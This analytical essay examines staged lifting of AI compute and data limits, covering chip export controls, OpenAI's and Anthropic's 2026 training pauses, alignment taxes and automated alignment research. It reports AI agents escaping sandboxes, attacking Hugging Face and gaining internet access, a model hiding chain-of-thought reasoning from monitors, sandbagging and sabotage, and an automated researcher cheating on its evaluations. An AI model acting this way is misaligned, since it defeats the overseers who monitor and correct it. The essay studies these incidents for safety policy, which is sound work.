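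Staged lifting therefore needs more caution with data than with compute. A regulator can raise a compute limit by one step, watch the results and stop if they are bad, but it would need to test the effects of hazardous data before releasing it, for instance by having a developer train a model on the data at a secure site and keep both there. The order in which data is released also matters more than the amount, and the least dangerous material should come first.

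O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more reversible step for companies that keep their models private. They could leave hazardous material out of training and let the model look it up in a database when working for trusted users. If this went wrong, the company could close the database. This approach would not work for models that anyone can download, because users could connect them to their own databases.

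The effect of releasing data also depends on how much compute developers have, because larger models gain more from the same text. If regulators held data back until developers had much more compute, releasing it would cause a larger jump in capability. Releasing ordinary text earlier would make the jump smaller, and regulators could keep the strictest limits for the small share of material that is dangerous in itself.

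None of these experiments lifted data limits in stages. The scaling studies compared separate models, each trained from scratch on a fixed amount of text, and O'Brien and colleagues returned material on one subject without testing a planned series of releases. A direct test would train one group of models on withheld text in several instalments and another group on all of it at once, with the same total compute. It would measure capability and how well safeguards work after each instalment.

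## Limits that were imposed and relaxed in practice, 2022 to 2026

Nobody has run a controlled test of lifting compute limits in stages either. But the US government has restricted the chips that China can buy since October 2022, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training. These cases work as natural experiments because observers can compare the affected developers' progress before and after each change, or with that of their rivals. A case can test the overhang argument only if the limit held developers back for a long time and then really ended.

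### US controls on chip sales to China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse them. The rule applied to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, which it could legally sell to Chinese customers. A year later the department rewrote the rule so that slower connections no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs far fewer operations per second than an H100 but has plenty of fast memory, so it suits inference better than training.

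These rules limited the performance of each chip but not the total amount of compute. A Chinese company could partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, though it would spend more on hardware and electricity.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026, officials would consider H200 licences case by case. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought, so the cap rises with American sales.

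Nvidia sold few H20 chips after the US agreed to grant licences for them again. It reported about $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security risks. This in effect replaced the US limit with a Chinese one, so Chinese developers never received the sudden increase in compute that would have tested the overhang argument.

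### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued on 13 January 2025, had a built-in schedule of rising limits but never took effect. It sorted countries into three groups, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by professional firms. Close allies were largely exempt. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, stayed under the existing controls. The Framework would have capped chip purchases by a middle group, which included most other US trading partners.

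Each country in the middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027 under ordinary licensing. Orders of up to 1,700 needed no licence and did not count towards this limit. A country could double its limit through an agreement with the US government. A company from the middle group could also apply for approval, country by country, to buy more. Its allowance would reach 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Approved cloud companies from allied countries had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the allied group and could place no more than 7% in any single middle-group country.

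The allowances were meant to keep data centres in the middle group at least a year, or one generation of hardware, behind what the most advanced models required. The gap would probably have been wider. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so a company with an allowance of 100,000 at the end of 2025 would have been two years behind. At its average growth rate, OpenAI would have passed 320,000 in late 2024. A company that reached that number at the end of 2027 would have been about three years behind, although it could have sought approval in several countries.

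The limit would therefore have tightened relative to the frontier even as the number of permitted chips rose. The company allowance was set to grow 2.7-fold in 2026 but only 1.2-fold in 2027, while leading companies' compute was growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI's own stock of chips is a better yardstick for one company's allowance than the growth of the whole industry, which Mondaq uses and which makes the schedule look even stricter. Mondaq calculates that 320,000 chips would need about 0.2 gigawatts of power, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres would add 68 gigawatts of demand by 2027.

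The Trump administration withdrew the Framework in May 2025, days before enforcement was due to begin on 15 May. Critics had called it too complex and warned that it would push countries in the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. Allies such as Poland and Israel resented being in that group. The administration preferred to negotiate with governments individually, and observers expected it to announce large chip deals with G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, which the Framework would have barred.

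The Framework never restricted anyone, so its withdrawal released no stock of unused compute and can't show whether lifting limits causes a jump in capability. It is better evidence about whether governments keep to a schedule. Belrose had worried that political pressure would build up over a long pause. This schedule was supposed to run until 2027, but a change of president ended it within four months.

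### Chinese models under the controls

The available measurements do not show Chinese models falling steadily further behind American ones, as they should have if chip controls worked as a simple compute limit. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model in a popular ranking based on users' preferences shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, though users may struggle to tell strong models apart. Epoch AI used its capability index to estimate that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. He was arguing that a short delay is a serious disadvantage in a close race, but his range fits Epoch AI's estimate.

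China was much further behind the United States in compute than in models. In May 2025, Mondaq estimated that China had about a tenth as much total compute and that its best domestic chip was four years behind. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenth as much is a lag of about 20 months. Chinese models were only 6 to 12 months behind, so Chinese developers seem to have made up much of the difference in other ways.

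A rough calculation shows how much:

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in the compute needed)

With a tenfold compute gap, a 12-month lag implies that the compute needed to match an existing model falls tenfold a year, and a six-month lag implies that it falls a hundredfold a year. Both rates are far above the usual estimate of about threefold but lie within Scher's range for catch-up progress. The calculation assumes that China's largest training runs are also ten times smaller. This may be wrong, because a country with fewer chips can concentrate them in a few companies. The true rate would then be lower.

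Stockpiles explain part of the difference. Chinese firms ordered chips early when they expected new controls. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China until the rules changed in October 2023. A stockpile delays the effect of a limit because developers can keep using the chips for years, but it loses value as rivals keep buying more.

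Chinese firms also obtained chips through subsidiaries, third countries and orders meant for foreign data centres. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, used a simulation to estimate that smugglers could bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China, though Mondaq warns that the real number may be far higher. That would be a small part of China's compute but enough to train an important model. If all 12,500 were H100s running at 15% to 35% of full speed, they would need 11 to 25 days to perform the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

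Distillation and better algorithms need no extra chips. DeepSeek-V3 contained several of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and a shortage of compute gives developers a strong reason to look for more. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, which would explain why Chinese models have followed American ones closely without overtaking them. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) believes that American companies have recently made distillation much harder and that Chinese developers have started to fall behind as a result. The commenter gives no measurements, but the timing could help show which explanation is right. The gap should widen soon after American companies restrict access to their models if distillation matters most, but gradually as the stockpiled chips age, regardless of access, if stockpiles matter most.

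The Chinese case probably understates how much a worldwide limit would slow progress, because Chinese developers could copy methods and outputs from American companies that faced no limit. Under a worldwide limit, the only unrestricted work developers could learn from would be models trained before the limit began.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused training after an agent based on two of its models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agent left its test environment and carried out the attack in mid-July 2026, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet.

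On 7 August OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. According to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

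On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the pause to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. That training had already resumed under tighter controls, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. The company continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

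In effect, OpenAI lifted its limits in stages. It reviewed tasks individually before allowing them to resume, prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to secure systems, and used small runs to decide when to start the large one. But the company set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed its models for severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said specialists in each kind of risk reported to its head of safety.

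The new monitoring may be a larger burden than the pause was. Automated classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to other AI systems, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. At fourfold annual growth, a company needs about seven weeks to add 20% to its compute, so for the monitored work, this lasting overhead is a larger burden than a two-week pause. The monitoring could also miss problems, since OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning if it detects that it is being monitored.

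OpenAI paused again on 20 September, 23 days after it restarted the large run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause to agents' unexpected behaviour towards government websites. Reuters gave a more specific trigger in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), reporting that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

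OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

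OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

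The September incident is stronger evidence about the safety margin than about capability. In late August OpenAI judged its controls good enough for its largest run, and within a month a model had found a way past some of them. The August checks had missed a serious weakness, whichever run that model came from. OpenAI then tried to break its own controls and found further flaws. A staged plan would do better to require such tests before each step, while keeping the power to stop training quickly if something goes wrong.

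### Anthropic's pause and delay

In late July 2026, Anthropic also revealed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. It later resumed some of that training.

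A longer delay followed without a new incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he thinks companies now need to slow down. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

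Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some but by no means all of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also dealt with over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and begun training sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company was revising its reinforcement-learning environments and pre-training data to improve alignment.

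Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay slowed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pre-training and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway.

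Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a filing to investors on 26 October, before its stock market listing, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even the critic at Tech Trenches accepts on these grounds that something changed. The staff transfers also took people off other work. But Anthropic did not necessarily do six weeks' less research, because it could use the extra time to find better methods for the run.

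According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a finished model, from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". When a limit on release ends, customers gain several months of progress in one day, but the developer already had the model.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also testing a limit on using AI to build more capable AI. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research may continue during the wait. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine the model before it helps build the next one. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor and wants a law requiring a longer wait.

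The cost depends on how much the new model would have speeded up research. If capability research continues with the previous model during the wait, the time lost is:

days lost = 14 × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the wait sets research back by just over two days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is seven days, and if it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is almost 13. The rule therefore has little effect while each model is only a modest improvement, but its effect grows as AI takes over research. It also means that in a series of models where each one helps to build the next, a new model can appear at most once every 14 days.

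Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expected outside regulators to have difficulty deciding this too. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful for building its successor.

### Whether capability jumped

None of these cases shows the jump expected under the overhang argument, but the company pauses were too short to test it. The table shows the estimated growth in available compute during each pause, assuming 4x growth a year. The last column shows how much capability the frontier normally gains in the same time, as a share of the gain from GPT-4o to o1 on Ho and colleagues' scale. This gain is roughly the largest jump a developer could have made by returning to its old trend all at once.

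| Pause | Length | Growth in available compute | Largest jump, as a share of the gain from GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 4% | 3% |
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 5% | 4% |
| Anthropic, pre-training | At least 6 weeks | At least 17% | At least 12% |
| Two-year freeze in the earlier example | 2 years | 16-fold | About 220% |

Current benchmarks could not reliably detect jumps as small as those in the first two rows. The actual jumps were probably even smaller, because both companies continued some research. Anthropic's delay might have a visible effect, but its new pre-training run has not started yet.

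Progress was also speeding up for other reasons. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected capability to grow much faster than in the past, according to 财联社. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR later estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, as WPXI reports.

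OpenAI paused partly because its models were improving so quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "Model progress is now extremely rapid", according to ETV Bharat. Faster progress after such a pause would be weak evidence of overhang, because the rapid improvement that prompted the pause might have continued. Comparing the two companies does not solve this problem, since both restricted their training in the same summer. Each could also learn from rivals that kept going, which would help it catch up even if it had no spare compute.

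The export controls lasted long enough to have large effects, but they kept chips out of China, so Chinese companies had no large stock of idle hardware to switch on. The H20 reversal might still have produced faster growth, but few chips arrived. Large deliveries of H200s would be a better test, particularly if they came within a few months and Chinese companies had data centres ready for them.

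Anthropic's January restart could provide a cleaner measurement of whether a company resumes at its old rate after a delay or catches up, which release dates and public test scores cannot show. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to that of employees. They could collect the data needed by recording how much compute capability research used each week before, during and after the delay, and by testing unreleased models at regular intervals.

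## Whether aligned or unaligned systems become feasible first as a limit rises

A compute limit applies equally to aligned and unaligned systems. If an aligned system takes more compute to build than an equally capable unaligned one, a rising limit permits the unaligned one first. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 to work on safety. Such delays help more if the extra compute needed to build an aligned system falls in the meantime.

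Researchers call this extra burden a safety tax or alignment tax. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides it into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the capability a model loses when developers align it. A development tax is the staff time, money and compute that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into one aligned enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later shortened it to about three months by reusing data and code.

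Leike suggests measuring the performance tax in inference compute. If an aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned model's performance, the tax is 100%. Without a limit, a developer can buy the extra compute, but under a binding limit it has to accept a weaker model or wait for the limit to rise.

Whether the extra compute for a safety measure delays an aligned system depends on what the limit covers. Under a cap on training runs, developers can still have a model answer each question twice, or have a second model monitor the first, because neither adds to the training run. A cap on a company's chips covers training and both of these uses. Neither cap removes the commercial pressure to skip safety work. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and a rival that avoids the tax gets a more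 capable model from the same permitted compute.

### How the tax may change with capability

*Safety tax functions*, an essay on dangerous technologies in general, treats the safety tax as varying with capability. Each level of capability, C, requires some level of safety, S, and the essay measures both by the investment needed to reach them. The tax is S ÷ C. At a 10% tax, every $100 spent on capability requires $10 spent on safety.

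Some safety problems have lasting solutions. Fire-resistant materials work even in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind, so S levels off and the tax shrinks as C grows. In computer security, each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings, so S has to keep rising. According to the essay, most technologies will probably combine the two patterns, with the tax climbing to a peak while researchers work on the main problem, then settling at a lower level that developers face indefinitely. Coordination is harder if the peak is high, arrives suddenly or lasts a long time.

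The essay's author expects the tax for AI to be unusually changeable, because particular advances could alter the trade-off between safety and capability. The tax would probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, a limit rising at a steady rate would pass through the most difficult range as quickly as any other. The tax at its peak would also be higher than measurements on today's models suggest.

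Safety is also a matter of degree. The essay draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and the curves lie far apart when nobody knows how hard alignment is. A regulator that accepted a 10% chance of disaster might think an aligned system was already feasible, while one that accepted only 1% might think such a system would need many times more compute.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a limit starts at 1 unit of training compute. An unaligned system with some dangerous capability needs 16 units, and an aligned system with the same capability needs 16 times as much again, or 256 units. If these requirements never change, the time during which only the unaligned system is feasible is:

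gap in years = log(tax factor) ÷ log(yearly growth of the limit)

The tax factor, here 16, is the aligned system's compute divided by the unaligned system's. The table also shows what happens if the factor falls over time, or only as the limit rises.

| Tax factor | Growth of limit | Unaligned system feasible | Aligned system feasible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 16 | 4x a year | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
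| Stays at 16 | 2x a year | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Halves every year | 4x a year | Year 2 | Year 2.7 | 8 months |
| Halves every year | 2x a year | Year 4 | Year 4 | None |
| Halves with each fourfold rise in the limit | 4x a year | Year 2 | Year 2.7 | 8 months |
| Halves with each fourfold rise in the limit | 2x a year | Year 4 | Year 5.3 | 16 months |

With a constant tax, the slower schedule postpones the danger by two years but doubles the gap. If the tax halves every year, it is eliminated within four years, and the slower schedule leaves no gap. Slow lifting therefore closes the gap only if safety improves during the delay. If safety improves only when developers can train larger models, slow lifting lengthens the gap, as with a constant tax.

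If a government raised the limit from 1 to 256 in a single step, both systems would become feasible at once, but a developer that skipped safety would need only a sixteenth of the compute. With the same chips, it could finish an unaligned system in one month, while a careful rival would need sixteen months to finish an aligned one. Holding the limit just below 16 until the tax had fallen would be better, but that requires knowing the unaligned system's threshold, which better algorithms keep lowering. If algorithms tripled the efficiency of both kinds of system every year, the constant-tax gaps would shrink to about 13 and 19 months, but the unaligned system would become feasible after 13 or 19 months instead of two or four years.

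A limit that allows unaligned systems but not aligned ones is dangerous only if some developer builds an unaligned system. Formal models of pauses also include assumptions about how safety knowledge grows and how likely a catastrophe is each month.

### What safety methods cost now

Companies have measured the overhead of running a few safeguards. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its first system for blocking jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) increased compute use by 23.7%. The next version added about 1% and blocked attacks more reliably. OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its research models at about 20%. The table shows how long a rising limit would take to make room for each safeguard's overhead if the limit covered inference as well as training.

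| Safeguard | Extra compute | Wait if limit rises 4x a year | Wait if limit rises 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 23.7% | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| OpenAI's research monitoring | About 20% | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | About 1% | 3 days | 5 days |
| Tax in the example above | 1,500% | 2 years | 4 years |

These waits are short, but the safeguards fall far short of making a system aligned. Classifiers stop users from extracting dangerous help, and monitoring catches some bad behaviour as it happens, but neither makes a model pursue the goals its developers intend. The drop from 23.7% to 1% does show that engineers can greatly reduce the overhead of a known safety method.

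Some alignment work has a negative alignment tax because customers want models that try to help them. Leike reports that people on average significantly preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Developers would do this kind of alignment work whether or not anyone required it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce its capabilities much more. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) further trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusals. The paper tested one set of examples with short, fixed reasoning and another with long reasoning.

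| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long-reasoning refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The refusal training took about ten minutes on eight chips, so nearly all the tax was lost performance. Losing performance did not guarantee safety either. In one of the two other models that Huang and colleagues tested, training on the long-reasoning examples lowered the score on a science test by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers at all.

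These were crude methods, and later ones do better. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes training on safety examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that such methods reduced the loss of general performance but that a slight loss remained.

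Making a model understandable takes far more compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models with most of their connections set to zero. The sparsest kept only about one connection in a thousand. The parts of these models that performed simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss, and researchers could trace some of them completely. But the models were extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues thought they were unlikely ever to match frontier models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) found that the method still needed substantially more compute than ordinary training. If verifying alignment required models like these, the tax might be well above the 16x in the example. Gao and colleagues hope to avoid most of the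 extra compute by using sparse models to explain existing ones, and have preliminary results.

### Whether alignment improves during a delay

The best evidence that the tax can fall quickly comes from experiments in which AI does the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five copies worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour using a single chip, and shared the result with the others.

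To guard against misleading gains, the researchers prevented the AI from seeing the test questions or copying behaviour from a stronger model. They also counted a method as a failure if it significantly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a safety test that the AI had not been optimising for. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

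Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, allowing each up to eight hours. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The AI's cost advantage is clearer. A 48-hour run with five copies costs less than $1,000, at about $4 an hour for each copy, while the human researchers received $150 an hour each.

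In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. This suggests that a model can help align a slightly stronger successor, though the audit covered only those ten problems and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

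A falling tax on measurable problems may be weak evidence that the tax is falling on the problems that matter most. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks have no clear test of success. AI researchers could make systematic mistakes on these tasks that neither humans nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. In the example, a regulator would see the tax factor fall to 1 and raise the limit while the real factor was still 16.

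Deliberate cheating could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few it tried to disguise a method that broke the rules. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts, but they warn that an AI more determined to get a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

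OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show why a regulator might struggle to tell whether alignment had improved. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Astra had more control over what it wrote there than Sol did, and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

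*Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* found that OpenAI's earlier models struggled to control their written reasoning even when they knew someone was watching, although larger models did somewhat better. In adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid secret messages in ordinary text, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because it may recognise when it is being tested.

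If written reasoning becomes a poor guide to what a model is doing, developers will have to replace a safety method that takes few resources with one that takes more. Competition could speed up that change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Safety experts told the magazine that the design did not necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would extend it until models did all their reasoning out of sight.

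A developer that kept its models' reasoning readable would then have to give up the efficiency gain. If a less readable design halved the compute the unaligned system needed, while the aligned system still needed 256 units, the tax factor would double to 32. On the 4x schedule, the unaligned system would become feasible six months earlier, while the date for the aligned system would not change.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

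A limit gives safety research little extra time if researchers need larger models to make progress. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes such a plan from OpenAI's former Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by first working out how to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. A limit too low to allow such a researcher would postpone most of the safety work along with the danger.

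Some failures may also be absent from today's models. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers cannot optimise against a problem that first appears at the frontier, because it has no benchmark yet. Other failures may appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Researchers can miss such problems, as the Astra example shows. Results from earlier models suggested that control over written reasoning was not yet a major risk, and OpenAI found the deterioration by testing a stronger model.

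A limit can also interrupt safety work by accident. During its August pause, OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems, but that work still had to wait for the move.

On the other hand, much useful research needs very little compute. A chip of the kind Chen and colleagues used can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in half an hour. Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval for training runs at 10²² FLOP, which is 5,000 times as much, and their stricter limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. The methods also worked on larger models than those used to find them. The AI systems that did the research ran on a frontier model, but a limit on new training runs would leave existing models in use. A severe cut in chips could make them harder to run.

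The opposing arguments concern different kinds of safety work. Under a constant limit, researchers could keep fixing known failures in existing models and making safeguards more efficient, but they would make less progress on failures that no existing model has. The tax would probably fall quickly at first and then level off until a higher limit revealed new problems. The likely outcome is therefore somewhere between the two falling-tax cases in the example. Waiting a long time at one level would bring diminishing returns, but raising the limit quickly would expose new failures before researchers had fixed the old ones.

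*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expects little from abstract theory, which needs no models, and is uneasy about relying on weaker AIs to align stronger ones, because that assumes development will be slow and coordinated enough for researchers to learn as they go. Lifting limits in stages might give researchers that time, but it would not remove the essay's other worry, that developers would reach the critical moment with ambiguous evidence about whether their methods worked.

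Leike thinks a high alignment tax matters less for AI that does safety research than for AI that companies sell, because the research AI doesn't have to compete for customers. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax raises the cost to only 11%. He suggests a tax of 10x or even 100x could be acceptable in some cases. Under a limit, developers could therefore use an expensive but trustworthy system for research first, if they could build one at all.

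### If no affordable tax is enough

The example assumes that an aligned system becomes feasible with enough compute. Researchers at MIRI think present methods cannot produce one. *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's views, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding. If they are right, the tax factor is effectively infinite. Developers could build the unaligned system once the limit passed 16 units, but no higher limit would let them build the aligned one, so every schedule is too fast until researchers find different methods.

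Delay could still be useful on this view. *AGI Ruin*, an essay that argues for a similar conclusion, says that none of the difficulties it lists would be impossible to overcome with 100 years and unlimited retries. It argues that developers will instead have to succeed on the first critical try and are not on course to be ready in time. Extra time might solve that problem, though extra compute would not, and a limit that rose on fixed dates could expire long before the necessary methods existed.

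*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes this. It considers an extreme case in which developers tell AI agents to prevent a takeover and give them enough power to carry one out themselves. The agents would have learned to follow instructions in training, where they had little power, and would have to keep following them once they could take over. The author finds it at least plausible that today's ordinary training would generalise that far. Critics compare AI training to evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use birth control; the author replies that people still want children.

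If that is right, the tax could be close to its current level, and the gap might last weeks instead of years. Experiments on small models cannot settle the disagreement, because none of those models had the chance to take over.

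## Economic models of pauses, safety research and catastrophe risk

A pause gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it also lengthens the period in which people live alongside AI that is not yet safe. Economic models of this tradeoff differ on when a pause should come, largely because they place the danger at different points in development.

### Risk from time and risk from advances

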